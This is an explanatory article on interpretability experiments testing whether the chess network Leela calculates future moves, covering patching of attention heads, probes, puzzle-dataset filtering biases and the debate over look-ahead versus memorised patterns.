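Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn, and patching L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 attention entries is the one that carries information from the target square of the third ply to the target square of the first.

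To test whether Leela's output depends on this connection, they set that single entry to zero. In the g6 example, this stops g6 from receiving anything from h4 through this head but leaves the rest of the head unchanged. The log odds of the correct ply fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one entry is surprising because Leela has about 1.5 million attention entries.

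This test is possible because the principal variation identifies a single entry for each puzzle. The important entry changes with the squares, so averaging each entry over many puzzles would hide which one matters.

Still, the effect is smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles. Leela may move the same information by other routes, and Jenner and colleagues say other heads might also carry information back from future plies. The comparison with the other 4,095 entries reverses when the opponent replies on a different square from the first ply, so L12H12 probably serves more than one purpose.

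### Blocking the consequences of the third ply

A player who imagines the rook on h4 also has to see what it does there. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns by hand to look for heads that might help with this. They found 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They call these piece-movement heads.

If the third ply is a rook move, the rook heads might compute what a rook on the target square would attack, and the team tested this possibility.

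1. Take the target square of the third ply and the type of piece that moves there.
2. In every head for that type of piece, set to zero the entries that carry information out of the target square.
3. Leave the entry leading to the piece's start square alone, so that the network can still represent the move itself.

One test, for a rook moving from d4 to h4, blocks the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4. This kind of blocking lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or choosing a random square, had little effect.

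For this experiment, Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles with solutions longer than three plies, so that there would be something left to work out after the third. The g6 example illustrates the method but would not be in the sample, because it ends with mate on the third ply. The results also provide little evidence about other pieces, because queen moves seem to rely on a combination of rook and bishop heads, pawns capture and advance in different ways, and the dataset has too few king moves to study.

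The 60% here is not comparable to the 10% for L12H12, because the rook version sets about 29 × 63 = 1,827 entries to zero, compared with one in L12H12. A large intervention can do damage for many reasons, so the controls matter. The random square is a fairly weak control, since most squares have little to do with the tactics. A better control would be a square next to the enemy king that plays no part in the solution. Jenner and colleagues also point out that these heads probably have simpler jobs, such as registering which squares a rook attacks now.

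### Reading the third ply with a probe

Patching shows that a square matters but not what information it holds, so Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the third ply's target square. They modelled the probe on attention head L12H12, whose attention is often strongest between the two squares of interest.

The probe takes the first ply's target square, t, and gives every square y on the board a score:

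score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

Here h(y) is the activation on square y, a list of 768 numbers. U and V are tables of learned numbers that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers. The dot multiplies the two short lists number by number and adds the results, so the score is high when the lists match well. The probe is called bilinear because its score depends on two activations multiplied together. The constant c is the same for every square and cancels in the next step.

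The scores become probabilities through a softmax:

probability of y = exp(score(y)) / sum of exp(score(z)) over all 64 squares z

For instance, if h4 scores 6 and every other square scores 0, the probability of h4 is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 63), or about 86%.

A second probe, with its own parameters, then predicts the start square of the third ply in the same way, beginning from the target square. Together, the two probes predict the whole ply. In training, the second probe receives the true target square, but in testing it uses the first probe's prediction.

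The team trained a separate pair of probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the other 30%. The probe for the target square was most accurate after layer 12, at 92%. The same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%, while picking a square at random would be right 1.6% of the time (1 in 64). The random network presumably beats chance because its activations still contain the position, and third plies often land in predictable places, such as near the enemy king. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for the whole ply, but the graph shows it for the target square.

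Because Leela solves every puzzle in the set, its top move is always correct, and the probe can take the first ply's target square, which it needs, from that move.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret. Removing the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did other disruptions of a similar size. Making Leela choose a different move by adding a direction would have been much stronger evidence, but the team had no such result.

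The changed positions could provide another check on the probe. With a pawn on h6, the rook no longer mates on h4. If the probe still predicts h4 when it starts from g6, it may be detecting that a rook can reach a square near the king. If it stops predicting h4, its output depends on whether the combination works.

### Why the reply has to be forced

If Black has two equally good replies that require different third plies, a probe can be right only half the time, however well Leela has calculated.

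If a share x of the puzzles are like this, the probe's accuracy can be at most 1 − x/2. For example, the limit is 80% when x is 40%. An accuracy of 92% means that x can't be much above 16%, so the filter on the opponent's reply seems to have worked reasonably well. Mates in two with several possible mating moves at the end lower the limit further, because only the mate in the solution counts as correct.

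If the reply were unpredictable, Leela might store information on two possible target squares, and the researchers would patch only one of them. The average effect of patching would shrink, and they could mistake this for weaker look-ahead.

### The missing effect on the opponent's square

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect on the target square of the second ply, the opponent's reply, although that square should matter too if Leela follows the line ply by ply. In most of their puzzles the first and second plies have the same target square, as in the g6 example, so they looked separately at the puzzles where the squares differ. The second ply's square still didn't stand out. Blocking L12H12 from carrying information from the third ply's square to the second's also had less effect than blocking it from carrying information to the first's.

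They suggest two reasons. Black's reply is obvious in these puzzles, so Leela may need little information about it. And losing that information doesn't make the first ply look worse, because White's sacrifice is at least as good when Black doesn't play the best reply.

The design of the changed positions may be a third reason. With a pawn on h6, Black still has to take the knight on g6, so whatever Leela stores about the reply may be nearly identical in both passes. Copying it between them would then change little, even if Leela depends on it.

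Cruz found further evidence that the model contains this information. In longer puzzles, patching a separate square for the second or fourth ply had no significant direct effect, but probes could identify both squares with high accuracy. The fourth ply was harder to predict than the fifth, even though the fifth is further ahead. The filter may partly explain this, since it requires an obvious reply at the second ply but not at the fourth.

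A researcher could test the third explanation by changing each position so that the opponent has a different best reply. If patching the second ply's square then has a clear effect, the original result came from the choice of changed positions. If there is still no clear effect, Leela probably handles the opponent's plies differently from its own.

### Repeating the tests with the value head

The first version of Jenner and colleagues' paper reported effects only on the policy head. For the conference version, they repeated the patching and blocking experiments and measured the change in the value head's log odds of winning. The results were very similar. Removing L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49, about as much as it had lowered the log odds of the correct ply. The only new finding was that L14H3, an attention head in the last layer, seems very important to the value head.

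This is only partly independent confirmation, because the two heads share the body of the network, where all of these interventions take place. But it removes some doubts about how the team measured the effect. The policy head reads each move from only two squares, which might favour certain squares, whereas the value head takes 32 numbers from every square. The changed positions also had to lower Leela's probability for the correct ply, which guaranteed some effect on the policy head, but they did not have to lower its probability of winning.

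Other researchers have reproduced the main results. Cruz got the same patching pattern with the same finetuned network. Sandmann and colleagues also found all three kinds of evidence, and their probe reached 90% on the puzzles that Leela solves. Their results were qualitatively similar even on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

### What the tests leave open

Together, the experiments are good evidence that Leela uses information about the third ply to choose the first in many of these puzzles. The probe result alone could reflect information that Leela doesn't use, and the patching result alone could reflect a square that matters for some other reason. Both results, along with the effect of the single L12H12 entry, are harder to explain without some connection to the future ply.

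The results on the filtered puzzles don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues list their focus on unusually complex positions as one of the main limitations and say they are not claiming that Leela looks ahead in every position. Jenner told Filan he guesses that some look-ahead always takes place, because it would be hard for a network to switch off a mechanism completely, but that it often has little influence because heuristics already give the answer. Testing this guess would require running the same experiments on ordinary positions, with an engine supplying the future plies.

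The team also doesn't know what algorithm Leela uses. Leela might start from an attractive mate on h4 and look for a way to prepare it, or start from the knight's move and work out what follows. Either method would make h4 important, and so would a stored pattern that includes h4. The team lists the lack of a precise description as its first limitation. They add that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, and that their margins of error cover only statistical error, while unknown systematic errors might be much larger. Between versions of the paper, they changed "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead to the slightly more cautious "clear evidence".

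They also did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz tried to test this with puzzles where Leela gives substantial probability to two first plies, A and B. Patching the third ply's target square in line B often raised the probability of A. This suggests that Leela has information about both lines, but not necessarily that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that makes B less likely tends to make A more likely.

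The value head avoids this problem because its estimate doesn't have to be split between moves. Jenner told Filan about an unpublished trial on a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack. Leela's evaluation stayed high when the team interfered with one of them, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, as if either attack were enough to keep the evaluation high. The team didn't pursue this because they had no easy way to find many such positions automatically.

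## Checking which tactics the filters overrepresent

The average effect in a look-ahead experiment depends on the mix of puzzles as well as on the network. Jenner and colleagues noticed that their filters had changed this mix. The first and second plies have the same target square, as in the g6 example, in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the puzzles they started from.

The original 900,000 puzzles included about 423,000 of these same-square puzzles, of which about 18,700 (4.4%) passed the filters. In the other 477,000, the first two plies land on different squares, and only about 3,800 (0.8%) passed. A same-square puzzle was therefore about 5.5 times as likely as a different-square puzzle to reach the final dataset.

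### Where the extra sacrifices come from

Jenner and colleagues attribute the shift to sacrifices. The solver often gives up a piece, which the opponent then takes. Such puzzles may be harder for a small network because it has probably learned that losing a knight for nothing is usually bad.

The rule on the opponent's reply probably adds to the shift, because capturing a piece that has just moved is about the easiest reply for Little Demon 2 to predict. A king move is harder to predict when the king can go to either of two squares, so the rule tends to remove puzzles with such replies. Counting the same-square puzzles after applying each rule would show how much each rule contributes.

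Testing for a shared square is slightly different from testing for a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues count a sacrifice when the solver's material balance falls below its starting value at any point in the principal variation. These four lines show how the two tests differ, with a knight worth 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

| Line | Same square? | Lowest balance | Sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6, pawn takes on g6, rook mates on h4 | Yes | −3 | Yes |
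| Rook takes rook on d8, king takes on d8, knight checks on f7 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Bishop to f6, Black takes White's queen on b3, rook mates on h8 | No | −9 | Yes |
| Queen checks on e4, king to g8, queen takes rook on a8 | No | 0 | No |

The square test counts an even trade of rooks as a sacrifice, and it misses a queen sacrifice when the opponent takes the queen on another square. Both tests take little compute, so it makes sense to run both.

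The filters also seem to favour sacrifices when the material test is used to identify them. Sandmann and colleagues studied "forgotten" puzzles, which Leela solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. Of the forgotten puzzles in a general collection of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, 57% involve a sacrifice, compared with 87.3% in a set of forgotten puzzles that passed the weaker-network filters. The odds of a sacrifice are about five times as high in the filtered set. This is close to the 5.5 for shared squares, but the agreement may be partly luck because the two sets also differ in other ways.

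In the same general collection, only 26% of the puzzles that Leela solves involve a sacrifice. Requiring Leela to solve the puzzle therefore probably lowers the share of sacrifices, but the rules based on Little Demon 2 raise it by more.

### How the results change when the squares differ

Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments on the same-square and different-square puzzles separately. The effects are generally much stronger in the same-square puzzles. In the different-square puzzles, patching individual squares, blocking the piece-movement heads and probing for the third ply all give weaker results with broadly the same pattern. Judging by the scales of their graphs, the largest average effect of patching any one attention head is about 0.15 in log odds in the different-square puzzles and 0.4 or a little more in the same-square puzzles.

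L12H12 is the exception. Its single entry from the third ply's target square to the first's matters more than its other 4,095 entries together in the same-square puzzles, but less in the different-square puzzles. This difference alone might not mean much, since it compares one entry with thousands, but removing the 4,095 entries also does more damage in the different-square puzzles than in the dataset as a whole, and no other intervention of this type has a larger effect there. L12H12 may have another function in these positions, but apparently a less important one, because patching the whole head has little effect.

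Most of what researchers know about L12H12 therefore comes from lines in which the opponent captures on the first ply's square. Sandmann and colleagues extended the result to puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In 61.6% of their filtered forgotten puzzles, the single entry had a larger effect than the other 4,095 together. But nearly all of those puzzles are sacrifices as well, so the replication doesn't broaden the evidence much.

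Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be "more interesting" for Leela, or that some of the components they found specialise in them. Another possibility is that different-square puzzles include more lines where the opponent has a real choice, whereas a capture on the same square is usually the only sensible reply. More choice for the opponent would weaken the patching effect whatever the tactic.

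A researcher could test this by comparing same-square and different-square puzzles in which Little Demon 2 gives the reply a similar probability, say 90 to 95%, and an engine confirms that no other reply is as good. If most of the gap disappears, it was due more to forced replies than to sacrifices.

### Labelling lines by their squares

A split into two groups is rather coarse, so Cruz introduced a notation that describes the whole line. It numbers the target square of each ply in order. The first square gets 1, each new square gets the next number, and a repeated square keeps its number.

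In the g6 example, the target squares are g6, g6 and h4, so the pattern is 112. In the sample puzzle from the Lichess file, White's bishop checks on e6, Black's king goes to d8, and the queen mates on f8. All three squares differ, so the pattern is 123. Cruz prefixes the pattern with M if the line contains checkmate and N if it doesn't, so these two become M112 and M123.

Two other three-ply patterns are common enough to study. In a 111 line, all three plies land on one square, as when a rook takes on d8, Black recaptures, and a second rook takes back. In a typical 122 line, a rook gives check on e8, Black blocks with a bishop on f8, and the rook takes the bishop.

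The pattern 121 is also possible in theory, but the solver's own piece normally still occupies the first square. The only exception is en passant, the one capture where the capturing piece doesn't land on the captured piece's square.

The labels ignore the squares where pieces start. To check this choice, Cruz split the 112 puzzles by starting squares, and the patching results hardly changed.

| Pattern | Effect of patching the third ply's target square | Attention heads with the largest effects |
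|---|---|---|
| 111 | Inseparable from the effect of the first ply's square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 112 | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 122 | Weakest | No head has a strong effect |
| 123 | In between | No head has a strong effect |

Patching L12H12 in the 112 puzzles lowers the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in any of these patterns. The roles of L11H10 and L11H13 are less clear. Patching them matters in 111 lines, but removing individual attention entries reveals little about which squares they connect.

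The results for 122 and 123 are probably the most important for anyone designing a dataset. Leela solves these puzzles too, and patching the third ply's target square still has some effect in 123 lines, but no single head stands out. Several heads may carry the same information, so that when one is patched, the others still supply it. Alternatively, Leela may rely less on the third ply to solve these puzzles. Patching groups of heads together would help distinguish these explanations, but the dataset first has to contain enough such puzzles.

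### Mating and non-mating lines

Cruz also found that the importance of particular heads depends on whether the line ends in mate. In 112 puzzles, the route through L12H12 from the third ply's target square to the first ply's matters more when the third ply is mate. The result for L12H12 is similar in five-ply lines, but L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more when there is no mate. Cruz concludes that Leela may use different mechanisms to process mating and non-mating positions.

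Part of this could be because more is at stake in a mate. If a changed position spoils a mate, the first ply goes from winning the game to losing a piece. If it spoils the win of a pawn, less depends on any one square, so every effect should be smaller. This could explain why L12H12 matters less in puzzles without mate, but not why L12H17 matters more.

The timing of the gain might explain why head L12H17 affects mating lines differently from other lines. In the five-ply lines where this head has a strong effect, it mostly carries information from the third ply's square to the first's. A mate in three is decided on the fifth ply, but other lines may already win material on the third. Comparing non-mating lines that win material on the third ply with those that win it on the fifth would show whether mate itself makes the difference.

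The share of mates affects the averages, and that share is growing in the Lichess database, so a study that repeats the L12H12 experiment on a newer download could find a larger average effect in the same network. For similar reasons, Cruz left mates out of the separate set of puzzles with two candidate moves.

### Lines of five plies

For five-ply lines, Cruz used the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had already filtered. In theory, five plies allow 52 patterns and seven plies allow 877. The rules of chess exclude many of them, but even a large dataset soon runs short of examples. Cruz analysed every pattern with at least 50 puzzles.

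How much the fifth ply's target square matters varies a lot between patterns. Cruz noticed that this seems to depend on the last three plies, which is easier to see when those plies are renumbered from 1.

| Five-ply pattern | Last three plies | Relabelled | Effect of patching the fifth ply's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | 223 | 112 | Strong |
| 11234 | 234 | 123 | Moderate |
| 11233 | 233 | 122 | Barely visible |

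The order is the same as for the third ply in three-ply lines. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela reuses similar mechanisms at different distances. L12H12 fits this idea in 11223 lines, where it carries information from the fifth ply's square to the squares of the third and first. If Cruz is right, a mechanism found in short sacrifices may also operate later in longer lines.

Some patterns don't fit. The last three plies of 12334 also relabel to 112, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth ply's square, but Cruz found that it carries information from the third ply's square. In 12233 and 12234 lines, no head has a strong effect.

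The account of L12H17 is also incomplete. Cruz describes L12H17 as a head for lines where the first two plies share a square and the last two don't, but patching it also has a strong effect in 11222, where the last two plies share a square, and in 12223, where the first two don't.

Cruz argues that these regularities are not cherry-picked, because the analysis covers every pattern with enough puzzles. This prevents a biased choice of patterns, but Cruz formed the hypotheses after seeing the results that support them. With dozens of patterns and 360 heads, some regularities will appear by chance. Lichess has added about two million puzzles since Cruz's download, so anyone can write down predictions for each pattern and then test them on the new puzzles.

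### The seventh ply

The evidence is much weaker at the seventh ply, where Cruz used about 2,200 puzzles with looser filters and no rule on the reply. Cruz also required the seventh ply to land on a different square from the solver's earlier plies, because patching could not otherwise separate their effects.

In most of the patterns, patching the seventh ply's square has a small effect. For the pattern 1123456, a probe can predict that square only slightly better from Leela's activations than from those of a network with random weights. The order of the patterns is also less clear, because lines ending like 122 still show the weakest effect but those ending like 112 and 123 are about equal. In the patterns 1112345 and 1234567, L12H12 seems to connect squares that Cruz could not identify.

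Cruz's probes for the third and fifth plies used the same puzzles and did better, so accuracy falls with distance within this set, and a shortage of puzzles doesn't fully explain the weak probe. Comparisons with the three-ply results are less reliable because the seven-ply set, which lacks the reply rule, probably contains more lines where the opponent answers on a different square. Effects are weaker in those lines even at the third ply.

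According to Cruz's abstract, the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead". It seems safer to say that Leela's activations contain a trace of the seventh ply in some patterns. A better test would be to apply the original filters to the current Lichess database and compare the third, fifth and seventh plies within each pattern.

### Reweighting the average

When the effect differs between groups, a researcher can estimate the average for another mix of puzzles by multiplying each group's share by its effect and adding the results. In an invented example, patching the third ply's target square lowers the log odds by 2.0 in same-square puzzles and by 0.8 in different-square puzzles.

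- Filtered mix: 0.83 × 2.0 + 0.17 × 0.8 = 1.80
- Original mix: 0.47 × 2.0 + 0.53 × 0.8 = 1.36

The average falls by about a quarter, although no puzzle's effect has changed. Weighting each same-square puzzle by 0.47/0.83, or 0.57, and each different-square puzzle by 0.53/0.17, or 3.1, makes the same correction at the level of individual puzzles.

The larger weights make the average less precise, because 3,800 puzzles now determine more than half of it. If effects vary equally within both groups, the margin of error grows from 0.04 to about 0.055. This increase is not a problem here, but a pattern with only 20 puzzles and a weight of 30 could move the average a lot by chance.

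Reweighting has more serious limits. It can't make the 0.8% of different-square puzzles that passed the filters resemble the 99.2% that didn't. The figure of 1.36 therefore describes puzzles that are hard for Little Demon 2, with the original mix of squares, rather than the average effect over all the original puzzles. Reweighting also can't account for types of position that are missing from the filtered set.

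Correcting one feature can also distort another. If different-square puzzles contain fewer mates, giving them more weight lowers the share of mates, which may move it further from its original value. A researcher can weight by both features at once, but this requires enough puzzles in every combination.

Reweighting also doesn't help find mechanisms that the original analysis overlooked. Jenner and colleagues picked out L12H12 because it had the largest average effect in a set where 83% of the puzzles are same-square. A head with an effect of 0.7 in different-square puzzles and none elsewhere would average 0.12 in that filtered set, compared with 0.37 in the original mix, so they could easily have missed it. Reweighting the results for L12H12 wouldn't reveal such a head, so the search over all the heads has to be repeated for each group, as Cruz did.

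Reweighting the test puzzles changes a probe's reported accuracy, but the probe has still learned mostly from sacrifices. To see how well it could do on other lines, a researcher has to retrain it on a different mix of puzzles.

### Checks for a new dataset

Anyone building a new dataset can run the following counts before experimenting on the network. They require only the solution line and a standard chess library.

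1. **Square pattern.** Take the target square of each ply from the Moves field and label the line. The target square is the third and fourth characters of each ply, because pawn promotions add a fifth.
2. **Mate.** Play out the line and check whether the final position is checkmate.
3. **Material given up.** Record the solver's lowest balance relative to the start. The amount is more useful than a yes or no, since giving up a pawn may have little in common with giving up a queen.
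4. **Checks and captures.** Record whether the first ply is a check, a capture, both or neither.
5. **Length.** Count the plies in the solution, and keep longer lines separate from three-ply lines that start the same way.

The filtered forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues show how lopsided a set can be. Sacrifices appear in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the correct move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%. At least 54.8% of the correct moves are therefore both, and at most 22.1% are quiet moves. Mates make up 45.6% of the puzzles, compared with 31% of the Lichess database in March 2026. Some of this imbalance comes from choosing puzzles that Leela forgets, so these percentages are not a target for other datasets.

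It is best to repeat the counts after every filtering rule. If the reply rule sharply increases the share of sacrifices, for example, the researcher can replace that rule with an engine check that accepts any forced reply, including a king move. The researcher can also add named themes, such as forks, to the list of features counted.

Each group also needs a minimum number of puzzles. Cruz's minimum of 50 is reasonable for some purposes. The spread of the patching effects in Jenner and colleagues' data implies a standard deviation of about 3, so the margin of error for a group of n puzzles is roughly 2 × 3/√n.

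| Puzzles in each group | Margin for one group's average | Margin for the difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 3,800 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With 50 puzzles, a researcher can easily tell an effect of 2.0 from no effect, but can only just tell 2.0 from 0.8, because the difference of 1.2 equals the margin. For comparing patterns, 200 puzzles per group seems a more sensible minimum.

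Groups shrink quickly when features are combined. Two different-square patterns, mate or no mate, and three lengths make 12 groups, so the 3,800 different-square puzzles would average about 320 per group, and some groups would have far fewer. Loosening the filters for only the small groups would make them hard to compare with the rest. It is better to start from more puzzles or, failing that, to merge similar groups before looking at any results.

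The same labels can help explain why patching has no visible effect in some filtered puzzles. Counting those puzzles by pattern would be less subjective than the case-by-case explanations that Jenner mentioned to Filan. If most of them were 122 lines, the missing effect would probably have more to do with that type of tactic than with the details of each position.

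## Separating calculation from memorised patterns

Leela's preference for the knight sacrifice on g6 depends on information about h4. That fits look-ahead, but it also fits p.b.'s suggestion that Leela has stored the whole combination as a pattern.

In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, p.b. writes that the difference is "not whether this information is there but how it got there". Look-ahead in p.b.'s sense is a general procedure built on two easier skills. The network predicts plausible plies, works out the resulting position, and judges it. Unlike stored patterns, this procedure would also work on combinations that never occurred in training.

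### Results that fit both explanations

Patching h4 and blocking L12H12 should both lower the probability of the sacrifice whether the model calculates or uses memorised patterns, since a pattern detector on g6 would also need information from h4. The probe's 92% accuracy is also compatible with memorised patterns. If each pattern includes the square where a piece lands later, a probe can learn to read that square.

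It is harder to explain with stored patterns why one mechanism serves many kinds of positions. Jenner made this point to p.b., mainly citing the attention heads. L12H12 connects the two target squares wherever they are on the board, and Cruz found that it plays a similar role in some five-ply lines. If the network had a separate detector for each combination, there would be no obvious reason for them to share a head. But p.b. accepts that patterns can share general components, such as one that computes whether a bishop can reach a square, and L12H12 could be another. The attention-head results therefore favour look-ahead, but probably only slightly. Jenner told Filan that the team could think of no other explanation for such strong effects, but that it is hard to be sure there isn't one.

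Jenner also doubts that there is a sharp boundary. Suppose the training games include a case where a black bishop drops back to h6 and blocks the rook's mate on h4. The network might generalise from it to varying degrees:

1. It recognises the block only when the rook is on h4, and gets h3 wrong.
2. It recognises blocks of rook mates anywhere on the h-column.
3. It recognises blocks of all rook mates.
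4. It also recognises blocks of bishop mates.
5. It also recognises blocks when a rook is trapping a queen instead of a king.

Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle of this range. According to p.b., all five steps are still pattern recognition, because look-ahead doesn't depend on how broad a pattern is. Their disagreement is partly about terminology, but researchers can test each step on the list.

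### Leela on composed problems

In a later test, p.b. gave Leela composed problems, which people invent rather than take from games. Composers usually want the solution to be hard to guess, and their positions look different from those in Leela's training games, so memorised patterns should help less.

The test compares Leela's move with the win probability from its value head. If Leela chooses the first ply of a mate because it has found the mate, that probability should be near 100%. If Leela only recognises a promising move, the probability could be much lower.

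p.b. scraped 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily regardless and the task is to win as fast as possible, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, including 1,274 mates in fewer than ten turns.

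Leela found the first ply in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems and did better on long mates than on short ones. Its estimated win probability was around 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% for those it missed. This estimate also depended heavily on material, and its average fell to zero when White was far enough behind, even though Leela had chosen the winning move.

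These figures allow a rough estimate of how often Leela found the mate. Suppose its win probability is 95% when it finds the mate and 30%, as in the missed problems, when it only guesses the first ply. If s is the share of solved mates that it really found, then

0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.40

and s is about 15%. The true share could be lower, because p.b. suspects that the gap between 40% and 30% comes from other differences between the solved and missed problems.

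The results for long mates are weaker evidence. As p.b. points out, the composer of a short mate has few later moves with which to surprise the solver, so the surprise tends to come in the first ply. A fairer test would compare short and long mates with first plies to which a weaker network assigns similarly low probabilities.

p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but conceded that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead.

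### Jenner's reply

Jenner's guess was that Leela doesn't really understand many of these problems and gets the first ply right partly by luck, because the move looks natural for other reasons. The filter with Little Demon 2 was meant to exclude such cases. (Jenner gives its limit here as 5%, which supports the lower of the two published figures.) Jenner also made some predictions about p.b.'s problems:

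- Little Demon 2 would give the right first ply a non-trivial probability.
- Leela would be much less confident than on the filtered puzzles.
- After finding the first ply, Leela would fairly often miss a later one.
- The patching and blocking experiments would show smaller effects.

Jenner considers the prediction about confidence easy to satisfy, because puzzles had to reach 50% to pass the filter. The prediction about later plies is probably the most useful, as testing it requires only Leela and the solutions. If Leela can't find the mate even after the first two plies have been played, it very probably didn't choose the first ply by finding that mate.

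p.b. had considered using a weaker network as a filter but expected an objection. Critics could say that p.b. had selected problems that networks are bad at and then shown that a bigger network is bad at them too. That is a fair concern for p.b., whose argument rests on what Leela fails to do. It has less force against Jenner and colleagues, because Leela has to solve every puzzle they keep.

Jenner and p.b. agree more than their exchange might suggest. Jenner finds it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. thinks that a network moving towards a real search algorithm would at some point discard much of its stored knowledge, as small networks do on toy tasks, and that Leela has not reached that point. Jenner isn't convinced that such a point exists, but agrees that Leela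 would be below it if it did.

The composed problems can help test how far Leela's abilities extend beyond familiar positions, and the low win probabilities suggest that any look-ahead is unreliable there. They provide little evidence about the game positions that Jenner and colleagues studied to find their evidence. The filtered puzzles can show that future squares matter in those positions, but not whether the mechanism would work on a new kind of combination.

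Combining the methods would be more informative. A researcher could take the composed mates that Leela solves, split them into groups with high and low win probability, match the groups on Leela's confidence in the first ply, and patch the third ply's target square in both. If patching has a much larger effect where the win probability is high, the square probably matters because Leela has found the mate. A similar effect in both groups would suggest that the square matters even when Leela hasn't found the mate, which fits stored patterns better than calculation.

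### A network tested on boards missing from its training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) controlled their network's training data. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move in positions from Lichess games. They removed about 2.5 million of roughly 528 million positions because these can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as positions with three white queens or with two bishops of the same side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on 1,000 puzzles with such positions and 1,000 ordinary puzzles.

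| Measure | Ordinary puzzles | Puzzles with excluded boards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 100% | 99.6% |
| Same move as Stockfish | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Whole solution correct | 58.8% | 54.7% |

With 1,000 puzzles in each group, the margin of error for the difference in whole solutions is about 4.4 percentage points, so the 4.1-point gap could be due to chance. The unusual puzzles also had slightly shorter solutions, which may have made them easier.

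This is impressive generalisation, but stored patterns could also produce it, because a third queen often has nothing to do with the combination. A rook can give mate on an open h-file however many queens are on the board, and the training data still contained plenty of such mates. The training data excluded positions with unusual sets of pieces, but a test for stored patterns has to exclude a tactic instead.

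The network did worse outside the puzzles. It chose Stockfish's move in 56.3% of ordinary test positions but only about 30% of those with extra pieces. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but 2.0% matched Stockfish's. Some of these boards may have many good moves, so the 2.0% probably understates how well the network played.

Results for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces in the starting position, seem to conflict. Ruoss and colleagues found that their 9-million-parameter transformer had a blitz rating of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960. The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues had almost the same Lichess rating in both, 1550 and 1571. But against weakened versions of Stockfish, its rating was about 200 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess.

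Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both games. If so, the network's decline doesn't show in its Lichess ratings because its opponents decline too. Missing opening knowledge doesn't fully explain the decline, because Stockfish played the first ten turns for both sides in the Chess960 tournament. A later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, is more cautious and describes the network's rule-following as robust but its strategic reasoning as more limited.

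### Varying familiarity for language models

Researchers who don't know what a model was trained on can still estimate how familiar a position is to it. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) made three sets of 500 positions. Positions in the most familiar set each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. Those in the second set come from ten random moves by each side and don't appear in the database. For the least familiar set, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

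The measure was average loss in centipawns compared with Stockfish's evaluation, capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. These results are for two models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
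| After random turns | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Random placement | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

Claude's 72.0% includes many answers that were cut off by a length limit. Without them, the rate is 54.3%. More reasoning helped GPT-5 in every set, but its average loss on random placements was still 299, compared with 12 in the openings.

The increase in losses is hard to interpret because randomly placed pieces may also create harder positions. The full Leela engine, searching for two seconds per position, lost an average of 53.7 centipawns in one set and 3.9 in another, presumably the random placements and the openings, which is 14 times as much. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 16 times as much, although the maximum loss of 1,000 limits how large that ratio could be. Because a program that searches shows a similar relative decline, the decline alone can't show that a model relies on memory.

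Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this problem and put more weight on the illegal moves, since the rules are the same in every position. That evidence is stronger, but the same measure won't work for Leela, whose policy head excludes illegal moves.

### What better tests would predict

A useful test for Leela would change how familiar a position is without changing how hard it is, or would directly control what Leela could have learned. The predictions below are for the two extremes, pure calculation and pure reliance on memorised patterns, and a mixture would fall between them.

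| Test | Stored patterns | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
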